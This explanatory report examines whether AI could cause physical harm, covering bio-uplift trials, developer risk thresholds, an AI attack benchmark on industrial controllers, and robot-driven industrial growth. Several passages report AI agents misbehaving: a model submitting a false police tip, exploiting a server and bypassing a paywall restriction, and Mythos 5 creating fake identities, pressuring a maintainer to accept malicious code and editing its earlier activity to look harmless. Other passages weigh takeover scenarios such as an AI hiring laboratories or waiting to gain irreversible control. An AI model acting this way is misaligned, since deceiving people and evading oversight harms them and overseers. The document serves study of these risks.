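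The second explanation fits at least one of the tasks, assembling DNA. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong recommendations for this task, and that both groups chose correct materials at similar rates. Researchers from SecureBio and the research institute RAND later read the AI users' conversations and notebooks. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), shows that many users had gone wrong before they started the physical work.

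In the original count, 56 AI users had chosen correct materials for this task but only 12 (21%) succeeded, so most seemed to have failed because of the laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of the 56 had used a plan that could have worked. Among those 29, the success rate was 41%. They call this an upper estimate because the people with bad plans might have failed even with good ones. People who planned more carefully may also have been more careful at the bench.

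Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the trial's results partly reflected the mistakes of mid-2025 models. They found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If they are right, a repeat of the trial could find more uplift even if novices have no more manual skill than before.

The same numbers can also support the sceptic's case. Even with a workable plan, 17 of the 29 failed at one simplified task. If novices had a 41% chance of completing each of three such tasks, only about 7% would complete all three. Participants also never had to buy equipment, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. A real project would include all of these stages, and the historical programmes had much of their trouble there.

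The evidence partly supports both sides. Many novices failed because they lacked hand skill or followed bad advice. Better models are already removing some of the bad advice, and practice would reduce some of the clumsiness, though nobody has measured how quickly.

### What the developers conclude

AI companies have to decide how to treat a new model long before anyone could run an eight-week trial with it. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the Active Site trial was under way. As a precaution, it treated the model as "High" in biological and chemical risk, a level it defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It did not have definitive evidence that the model could give that help. OpenAI also put the later GPT-5.6 at that level.

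Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons risk, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind. In September 2026, Anthropic treated its model Claude Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, though it found it difficult to be fully confident that the model had. It decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

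Anthropic based the second decision mainly on the model's own weaknesses, rather than on the need for hands-on laboratory skill. It found that the model had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and tended to make mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. In its tests, users who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught more of the errors, while other users carried them forward. The novices in Active Site's laboratory may also have carried forward errors they did not catch.

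In one planning exercise, teams of biologists worked on a defensive problem with help from people skilled in using AI. Specialists scored only slightly higher than biologists from other fields, and graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

Anthropic has not always been so confident about CB-2. It called the judgement for the earlier Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models, and thought that a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026), Anthropic again decided on CB-1 but not CB-2.

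Anthropic came to the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of another planning exercise. In one of its two scenarios, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that nobody knows what score would have changed it. In *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, MCNAIR asks Anthropic for larger tests with people and independent risk assessments.

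The companies' ratings don't contradict the Active Site result, because they are decisions about how much protection to apply when the evidence is unclear, and they rest mainly on planning exercises and computer tests. A company can sensibly restrict a model that has a small chance of making a terrible event more likely, even if most novices using it would fail. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, explains that the public can use Fable, a version with strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Such safeguards have not always worked well. In the mid-2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards.

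### Trained people and robots

The need for hands-on laboratory skill offers little protection against people who already have it, since they don't need AI to supply it. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of people using its models for worrying biological research, and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the users were scientists. However, a scientist who is good at one kind of work may still lack the skills for another.

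How much this matters depends on how many people want to do harm. Imagine a country of 100 million adults, one million of whom have laboratory training. If one adult in a million would try to cause an outbreak, that makes 100 would-be attackers, about 99 of them untrained. The need for hands-on skill would then stop most of them, and AI that made up for their lack of it would greatly enlarge the threat. But the trained attacker is the most likely to succeed, and a trial with novices can't measure how much AI would help that person. A commenter on *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, a response to the trial, suggests randomising about 100 experts in the same way. Experts might benefit more than novices, because they recognise bad advice, or less, because they already know most of what the model could provide.

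An AI with harmful plans of its own would have even less reason to rely on novices. It could try to hire a commercial laboratory, whose staff already have the skills. The staff could also recognise and refuse a suspicious request, so protection would depend on their alertness rather than on the difficulty of the work. The Active Site trial didn't test this scenario.

Laboratory robots could replace some hand skills, because a robot that handles liquids the same way every time doesn't need years of practice. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes early cases in which AI chose the experiments and people carried them out, and says that it may become possible to automate the laboratory work too. AI companies' testers have begun to look for the relevant abilities. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* includes a test of whether the model can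 write code to operate a laboratory robot.

In *LabApprentice* (November 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for a robot and laboratory instruments. People still designed the experiments, operated the bench and judged whether each criterion had been met, so the laboratory was far from running itself. But the AI controlled the equipment directly, whereas the beginners in the 2025 trial could only ask AI to explain what to do.

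Automation would change who needs laboratory skill, but it wouldn't remove the physical bottlenecks, and someone would still have to buy, stock and repair the machines. Once a company has built a reliable automated laboratory for making medicines, much of the tacit knowledge is in its equipment and software, and a user may need only permission to run an experiment. The company's checks on its users would then matter more than their manual skill.

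## Can AI cause physical harm through machines and people it reaches online?

AI has no arms or legs, as Cantrill's daughter says, but pumps, furnaces and power grids already take commands from computers, and people take instructions by email. Yudkowsky and Soares make this reply in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, another page of the online supplement to their book. They compare an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. It could get help by paying people, tricking them, blackmailing them or just asking. With internet access, it could also do anything a remote worker or hacker can do from a computer, including taking over connected equipment. They say an AI could also act through robots, but think a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

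The prison comparison makes this look too easy, because a crime boss already has lieutenants who know him, fear him and expect their share, whereas an AI would usually have to start with strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares have better evidence about whether an AI can get people to act just by asking. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter its users, so many users demanded it back that some OpenAI researchers were surprised. The model hadn't been trying to win supporters. Language models have also planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and hundreds of people turned up for a Halloween parade that a language model had made up. So text on a screen can bring people to a pleasant event, but a request to do something dangerous or illegal would meet more resistance.

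A machine carries out any valid command an AI sends it, but it can do only what its builders designed it to do. An AI could also work through people, who can improvise but may wonder what its requests are for.

### How software moves a pump

Most industrial equipment gets its commands from a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors. When a pump fills a water tank, for example, the PLC reads the water level from a sensor, compares it with the level the operators have set, and switches the pump on or off. It repeats this cycle, usually many times a second, so it can respond as the water level changes.

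The PLC keeps the set level and many other values in its memory. Computers on the plant's network can read these values and often change them, because operators need to adjust the plant from a control room. An intruder who changed the right value could overfill the tank remotely. But many values have no effect on the water, and the PLC's program may overwrite others on its next cycle. A change that affects the water may also trigger an automatic protection that lowers the level again.

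People have already shown that code can break heavy equipment. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, infected the controllers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators saw normal readings, and outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 of them. In 2014 Germany's federal cybersecurity agency reported a cyberattack on a steelworks. So many control components failed that the staff couldn't shut down a blast furnace properly, and the agency described the damage as massive.

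Stuxnet also supports the engineering objection. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The attackers spent years on it, needed detailed knowledge of that one plant, and reportedly tested the worm on centrifuges of the same type. Like builders, they had to experiment on physical equipment. How much AI changes the danger depends largely on whether it can replace that preparation.

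Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report in *Cybersecurity AI in OT* that an AI agent built by their own company, Alias Robotics, came sixth among more than 1,000 teams in a 48-hour industrial security competition in October 2025. It solved 32 of the 34 problems, although they stopped it after 24 hours. People fetched the problems, submitted the answers and gave the agent some hints. The problems involved analysing files and recorded network traffic, so the agent never had to deal with a physical process.

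### Five AI models and four controllers

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) was a much more direct test. It connected four commercial PLCs to simulated plants. The simplest plant was a single tank, and the others were a heating process, a combined level and temperature process, and four linked tanks. For each plant, the researchers chose a harmful state, such as too high a temperature, and told an AI agent to cause it and hold it for 30 seconds.

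The agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the plant and some live readings. It had to work out how to communicate with the PLC and which stored values mattered. Five AI models each tried every combination of four PLCs and four plants three times, for a total of 240 runs. Each run could last up to an hour or 100 actions.

| How far the run got | Runs |
|---|---|
| Never got a valid reading from the PLC | 98 |
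| Got a reading but never changed a value linked to the process | 5 |
| Changed such a value but did not disturb the process for even five seconds | 22 |
| Disturbed the process but could not hold the harmful state for 30 seconds | 40 |
| Held the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

Overall, 75 of the 240 runs succeeded (31.3%), but the rate varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs (79%), and at least once with every combination of PLC and plant. The other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192 runs (19%).

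Many failures came from communication problems rather than from the plant itself. Of the 98 runs that never got a reading, 96 involved the same two PLCs, whose communication systems most of the models couldn't work out. Zhou and colleagues regard this as a temporary obstacle. When they gave the agents one standard way of communicating with a software version of a PLC, all 60 runs got as far as changing a value linked to the process.

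Controlling the plant was a separate difficulty, which engineers would expect to be serious. The agents had to allow for delays, automatic corrections and variables that affected each other. After changing a relevant value, they succeeded in 25 of 34 runs with the single tank but only 11 of 33 with the four linked tanks. But GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a relevant value, while the other models succeeded in 37 of 97. It worked out how to control an unfamiliar process within an hour by changing something, watching the result and trying again.

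In a comparison on two of the PLCs, the success rate after a relevant change rose from 44.2% to 64.0% when the agents had extra readings from the plant. This fits what Cantrill and Dullien say about learning from the physical world, because the agents did better when they could see more of what their actions had done. But a connected plant's sensors provide these observations automatically, so an attacker may not need anyone to attach a probe.

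The 31.3% figure applies to the study's test conditions, not to an AI's chance of wrecking a real factory. The researchers gave the agents access to the PLC's network at the start, which a real attacker would first have to gain, and deliberately set up the controllers to accept changes. The plants were simulations, so the study couldn't show whether any equipment would have broken. No operators were on duty to notice something odd and press the stop button. Failure also had no consequences for the agents, because the researchers restored everything before the next run.

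Access to machines might be easier to get than it should be. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe an earlier test in which their agent, working partly under human direction, found weaknesses in a heat-pump maker's systems that would have let outsiders change heating settings remotely. They told the company in June 2025, but the weaknesses were still there more than 120 days later, even though some could be fixed with a configuration change. This is only one company, so the case doesn't show how common such delays are.

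### Hiring strangers

RentAHuman, a website that launched in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise for people to do physical tasks. Within two weeks it reported 539,000 registered workers. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 jobs publicly visible on the site on 20 February.

Of these, 99 came through channels meant for software rather than the ordinary website. That doesn't prove that an AI posted them, because people can use the same channels. One account had the name of a coding assistant, and another, "Clawdia", wanted an urgent delivery, but Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out that a person was running either account. The clearest abuse they found was by people using the site to buy things like fraudulent accounts.

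The site was also bad at getting jobs done. Its records listed 37 jobs as completed, but 35 showed no worker. More than 90% of the jobs could be done remotely, so few involved physical work in a particular place. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter who had done plenty of casual work describes earning nothing. One of the two researchers also tried a small job, which was to follow an Instagram page and send proof, but was never accepted or paid.

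The 303 jobs still attracted 50,953 applications, with median offered pay of $25 per worker. Applicants had no reliable way to tell who was hiring them. The site labeled almost every employer as human in its data, including all 99 that came through the software channels.

The hope that people will recognise and refuse a suspicious request is better founded for skilled work than for simple errands. The staff of a commercial laboratory can ask what an order is for and know enough to judge the answer. Someone who delivers a parcel for $25 sees only that errand, which may be harmless in itself. But an AI could not get a stranger to run a chemical plant this way, however many people applied. Human criminals could already hire unwitting helpers, so AI would mainly make it cheaper to do so on a large scale.

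### A false tip and some fake accounts

In July 2026 two of Anthropic's models tried to mislead real people, though nobody had told them to. Neither incident caused any physical damage.

A false message can have physical effects when the people who receive it have the power to act on it. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for random web pages and then carry them out. The tip was recorded as spam and never reached the police, who learned about it from Anthropic almost 12 weeks later. If detectives had believed it, they might have wasted days or questioned an innocent person.

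The tip was one of several unintended actions that Anthropic found when it reviewed its tests and its own use of Claude. In other cases, Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a flaw in the server's software, or got around a restriction to reach paywalled data. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal.

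The second incident was more serious. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had given several models a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It left their internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure everything the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took such action in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

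In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to other people to persuade them to run malicious code. One suspicious recipient opened the code in an isolated environment built for that purpose.

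The test itself partly explains this behaviour. In some runs AISI had set up the task wrongly, so that the agent believed it could not succeed within the rules. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. The agents may also have thought the people weren't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

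AISI (2026) confirmed in October that the attack had caused no real-world harm. The people the AI agent tried to deceive saw through it, so the incident is weak evidence of what AI can achieve through people. It is stronger evidence of what AI agents may attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed tricking people as something a superintelligence could do, and a much less capable system tried it to finish a test.

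### Is it easier to destroy than to build?

The Hacker News reader who brought up Stuxnet argued that destroying things is generally much easier than creating them. If so, years of building things may lead engineers to overestimate how hard it is to cause harm. One wrong resistor kept Oxide's network card from starting. The fault was frustrating and took skill to find, but it would have been exactly the result a saboteur wanted.

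A machine with 50 essential parts stops if any one of them fails. Engineers know from experience how many small things can ruin a project, and they offer this as a reason an AI's plans would fail. It is also a reason an AI might easily ruin what people have built.

In a related argument about society, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires people to sense what is happening, decide what to do and then act, and they can lose control if any one of these fails. The paper concludes that people can lose control without an AI gaining it, because disruption alone may be enough, and that AI far below superintelligence could cause this. For example, an AI that cut off a town's electricity would stop people from heating their homes even if it could not run a power grid.

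But stopping a machine is much easier than making it fail dangerously. Engineers expect parts to fail, so they design hazardous plants to shut down safely when something goes wrong. In 2017 attackers used the Triton malware to get into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, and the investigation exposed the attack. To cause an explosion, the attackers would have had to understand the process and its protections much better. Stuxnet's makers did understand their target, but it took them years. In PLCBench, 62 runs changed a relevant value but failed to hold the harmful state. Dangerous sabotage therefore requires some of the same experimentation as other engineering, though GPT 5.5's results suggest that AI may be able to learn it quickly.

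The argument also doesn't apply to weapons that somebody must first make. A new pathogen would be destructive, but someone would have to produce it, and what engineers and biologists say about failed experiments still applies to that work. The argument is strongest where people have already built something dangerous or indispensable and connected it to a network.

### Repair and response

Engineers can reply that people repair damage. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours, although the control systems took months to recover fully. Iran replaced its broken centrifuges and went on enriching uranium. Chin and colleagues make the similar point that people who lose control at a lower level need not lose it at a higher one. A country can lose a power station for a month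 and still govern itself, feed its people and build another.

To cause a catastrophe by sabotage, an AI would have to do a great deal of damage at about the same time. Suppose it tries to attack 100 plants, has a 5% chance of getting into each one, and then succeeds 31.3% of the time, as the agents in PLCBench did. Its chance of damaging any one plant is 0.05 × 0.313, or about 1.6%. If the attempts are independent, it has a 79% chance of damaging at least one plant, but it would damage fewer than two on average and is very unlikely to damage most of them.

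The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the outcome at each plant is independent of the others. If all 100 plants use the same controller with the same flaw, an attacker who finds that flaw could use it against all of them. The average number of plants damaged would still be fewer than two, but that average could reflect a small chance of damaging dozens at once. Varied equipment, which most of the models in PLCBench struggled with, would protect against this because an attacker would have to solve a different problem at each site.

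Damage accumulates when an attacker causes it faster than people can repair it. If crews can restore 10 substations a week and an attacker disables 12, the backlog grows by two a week. The same physical bottlenecks that would delay an AI's factories would also delay the replacement of whatever it destroyed. A utility may wait two years or more for a new large power transformer, so a region that lost more of them than it had spares could not recover quickly.

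People also respond to attacks. After one plant fails suspiciously, others can disconnect their controllers from outside networks or switch to manual operation, which makes the next attack harder. But people have to notice the attack first. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but by then the agents had been acting against real people for up to three days. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, and says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A failed power station would attract attention much sooner than a fake account, though its owners might at first blame a faulty part.

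The threat of a human response would most deter an AI with a long-term plan. If an AI wanted lasting control, sabotaging a few pumps could ruin its plan, because people would investigate and might shut it down. It would do better to wait until it could do something people couldn't undo, such as gaining control of nuclear weapons, if that were possible. But Mythos 5 was only trying to finish a hacking challenge, and the threat of a response may do little to deter an agent that has no long-term plan to protect.

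## How soon could robots and AI-run factories replace human labour?

An AI that killed everyone today would probably stop running soon afterwards, because nobody would remain to operate the power stations, repair the networks or make new chips. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, made this argument in 2023. He wrote that few if any robots had the agility to fix overhead power lines or underground fibre-optic cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarises an earlier article in which Lee gave five reasons not to fear rule by machines.

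An AI would need some of this work much sooner than the rest. Most power grids would fail within days without operators and fuel deliveries. Servers can last for years, so a stock of spares could delay the need for new chips. Eventually the AI would need chip factories and the mines, chemical plants and toolmakers that supply them.

Lee's argument applies only to an AI that understands this dependence and wants to keep running. It does not rule out an AI that takes control and keeps people at work. But an AI that wanted to outlast humanity would have to wait until machines could do all the essential jobs.

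Lee doubts that an AI could end its dependence on humans in secret. Replying to a reader, he imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers that wanted to build a robot army. It would need a permit for a large factory almost anywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Skilled workers would realise what they were making, and some would tell the government. If the AI built on an empty Pacific island instead, it would need to build ports and airports before the factories, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries.

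This is a good argument against the threat of a secret robot army, but a much weaker one when companies build robots openly, with permits and willing workers, to meet customer demand. Lee accepts that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it then turned against them. The risk therefore depends largely on how soon ordinary business could make human labour unnecessary.

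### Robots in paid work

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 that year, and the total grew by 9%. At that rate, it would double in about eight years. Most of these robots are arms that weld, paint or move parts, and they usually repeat motions programmed in advance. People still install them, supply them with parts and repair them.

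Humanoid robots get more attention than robotic arms because they could, in principle, take over jobs in workplaces designed for people. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, compared with 570,000 robotic arms. Humanoid production had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base. Most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, because most humanoids couldn't yet do much useful work.

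Production has kept growing quickly. Yu (2026) reports in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* that manufacturers shipped more humanoids in the first half of 2026 than Denain and Rivière estimated for all of 2025. Executives at the Chinese manufacturer Agibot predicted that 2026 would bring large-scale commercial use, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). But Sellers (2026) points out in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that most humanoids were still in laboratories and showrooms in late October.

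Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that only a few thousand are working. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes his estimate and examines the accounts of Agility Robotics, which in November 2026 became the first US-listed company that makes only humanoids. In the first half of the year, Agility sold no robots and had revenue of $174,362. Nine facilities had committed to using its robots, but its main customer had only three of them.

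Agility also has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, which it is due to ship in 2027. The buyer is a related party, so the order is weaker evidence of demand than one from an independent customer. The order works out at $300,000 per robot, though the price may include software and service.

Robots' reliability matters as much as their number. If a robot performs 2,000 actions in a shift and gets 99.5% of them right, somebody has to deal with ten failures. One person might look after several such robots, which could save a warehouse a lot of money, but the warehouse would still need that person.

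### Hands, touch and software

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, doubts that today's humanoid robots will learn to use their hands well. He argues that human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch, which current training methods leave out.

Robot hands still fall far short of human hands. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* compares the roughly 17,000 touch receptors in a human hand with the 94 sensors in a hand from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, while a hand that NASA built for its Robonaut 2 could carry nine. Researchers are working on artificial skin and muscles, and AI could help them choose materials and designs, but they would still have to test how well a new skin survives a month of hard use.

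Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks software is the main limit on robots. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), he argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through machines. Some amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers on a cable and no sense of touch. Robot hands are already better than split hooks, so Binder concludes a sufficiently intelligent controller could do a great deal with them.

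A reader of the Inference Magazine essay similarly argued that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot remotely within hours, so an AI smarter than people should manage at least as well. If a person can make a robot fold sheets by remote control, its body is evidently good enough for the task.

A demonstration like this doesn't show that the robot could do the job quickly, or every day for a year without breaking. But Binder's argument is convincing for much factory work, because engineers can bring each part to the machine in the same position and attach the tool directly to its arm. Denain and Rivière also note that better software has often made up for limited hardware, allowing robots to perform precise tasks with only simple grippers.

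Brooks's doubts matter more for repairs. A technician may have to reach behind a cabinet and find a loose connector by touch, and each breakdown is different. Repairs also make up much of the work on Lee's list, including fixing cables, power lines and servers. An AI might therefore be able to run a robot assembly line years before it could do without electricians. Engineers could shorten that gap by designing equipment that robots can service, but they would first have to replace much of the existing equipment.

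### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated how quickly AI-run industry could grow. They called it a rough research note and warned that they were less confident in its methods and conclusions. They assume that AI can already do the thinking and expect growth to come in three stages: AI-directed human labour, autonomous factories and nanotechnology.

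While people still do the physical work, AI could direct them. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones, so that an AI could watch them and suggest improvements as they work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this guidance could double what each worker produces, that better organisation could triple what firms produce, and that office workers moving to manual jobs could double the manual workforce. Together these give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which they round to about ten times today's physical output.

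This first stage could start soon after AI became capable enough, because it needs no new robots. But a tenfold increase looks optimistic. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average partly because they already have better workers and newer machines, so the first two factors overlap. Extra workers also need equipment. A second driver can keep an excavator busy at night, but a fourth or fifth would have nothing to drive. The AI would also still depend on human workers, however much they produced.

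That dependence would end only with fully autonomous factories. Davidson and Hadshar imagine a network of factories that together make all the machines the network contains, so that each generation of machines can build a larger next generation. They don't expect any single robot to build a copy of itself.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect this growth to speed up, because products usually get cheaper to make as manufacturers make more of them. If the cost of making a robot halves, manufacturers can make twice as many for the same money. Based on the history of other industries, they guess that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

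Suppose the number of robots doubles in the first year, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the next three take nine months. The number of robots grows 512-fold in just over five years, compared with nine years at a constant rate of one doubling a year.

For the last stage, nanotechnology, Davidson and Hadshar suggest doubling times of days or weeks. Nobody knows whether the necessary machines are possible, so their estimate relies on comparisons with animals. Fruit-fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. This shows that physics allows complicated things to multiply quickly, but it is weak evidence about industry, because flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made and don't have to smelt steel or manufacture chips.

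Davidson and Hadshar also extend the cost trends until robots use 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. In the most aggressive version of this calculation, the number of robots eventually doubles in less than a second. No factory could do that, so the trends must stop holding long before then.

### Two ways to estimate the first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar's first method asks how long a factory takes to produce its own value in new equipment. In 2022, US manufacturers had about $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. Their value added, which is what they sold minus what they bought from suppliers, was about $2.6 trillion. (The note prints billions, but that must be a slip, since a single advanced chip factory can cost more than $5.4 billion.) If all of this output were new factories and machines, then

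doubling time = 5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

This estimate of the doubling time could be too short, because complex factories often take more than a year to build and the calculation leaves out labour, which is roughly half of the total cost. But autonomous factories could run day and night, and Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They conclude that the doubling time would be about a year or less.

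Their other method asks how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock could do three times as many hours, and with expert AI control it might do twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth $40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, then

payback time = 100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months

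Davidson and Hadshar consider this too short, mainly because the price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. Suppose a $10 million factory makes 1,000 robots a year for ten years. The factory's cost then adds $1,000 to the price of each robot. But if the number of robots has to double within a year, that year's robots must cover the whole cost of the factory, which adds $10,000 to the price of each. If the doubling can take two years, the factory adds $5,000.

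Building robots faster also costs more. To double the number of robots in five months, companies would have to build new factories in weeks, although a factory now takes one or two years. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

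The two methods give similar answers, but this is partly because Davidson and Hadshar adjusted both by guesswork. They put less weight on the second, which also values a robot's work at $240,000 a year. That value holds only while human labour is scarce, and it would fall as robots became common. In the note's main text they suggest that the first doubling would take about a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years".

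### Counting the suppliers

A factory can't copy itself unless the mines, power stations and steelworks that supply it expand too. Binder accounts for these suppliers using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He assumes that robots and computers replace human workers and that production methods stay as they were in 2017, then calculates how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

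The result is much faster growth than today's because the present economy reinvests little of what it produces. People consume about four-fifths of output, and much of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would make little sense now because nobody would be available to staff them.

In the first part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder adds the main complications one at a time. For factories that run around the clock with normal stops for maintenance, he gets these growth rates:

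| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Also the cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Also costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Also construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Also consumption by people | 0.32 | 26 months |

The doubling time is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate. Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000, a tenth of the price implied by Agility's order. But if robots and the computing they need both cost ten times as much as he expects, the doubling time in the second row rises only from 11 to 18 months, because robots would be a small part of an economy made up mostly of construction, machinery, metals and energy.

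Energy is the tightest limit. In the solar power section of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that an industry using today's solar panels would need about 1.6 years to generate enough energy to replace itself, including the energy its suppliers use. If new panels immediately start powering the production of more panels, solar power could double in about 1.1 years (1.6 × ln 2). The rest of the economy could not keep growing faster than its power supply.

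Binder then asks how far better engineering could reduce this time. Today's solar panels are heavy because they have to last for decades. In an economy that doubled every few weeks, a panel would need to last only a year, so it could be a thin plastic film that robots unroll across the ground and staple down. Such a system, with batteries and 1,000-kilometre power lines, would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it. After allowing for construction delays and the need to build the factories that make it, the system could double in 16 days.

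The 16 days are a limit set by energy, and Binder doesn't claim that a whole economy could grow that fast. The design needs a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and researchers have tested one of its battery materials for only hundreds of hours. At five or six times the world's present energy use, the panels would also exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium, although iodine also exists in seawater and other designs might avoid caesium. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips could be harder to multiply than solar panels because their supply chains are longer.

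### What could slow it down?

Input-output tables measure goods in dollars, so they can hide a shortage of one crucial part. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gears that turn a motor's fast spin into a slower, stronger movement. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's present output of some types would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers bought all of it. More dexterous hands would need many more gears.

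New factories also take time. Denain and Rivière think that with unlimited money, a Chinese company could open a robot factory in six to nine months, while a Western one would typically need two years or more. Converting a car plant can take less than a year. During the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic-rubber industry almost from nothing, despite enormous government spending.

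Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could be making 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030 if demand soared at the end of 2027. If 10 million were at work, each doing the work of three people by running day and night, they would replace 30 million workers, less than 1% of the world's workforce. But Denain and Rivière assume that people run the expansion and leave out robots that help to build more robots.

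Rapid growth would force miners to use poorer ores, but mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's automated economy, so even large increases in its costs would have little effect on growth. He estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines might need two or three times as much equipment for the same output. Oil is an exception, because cheap supplies would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Switching to solar and nuclear power would then lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years at today's costs.

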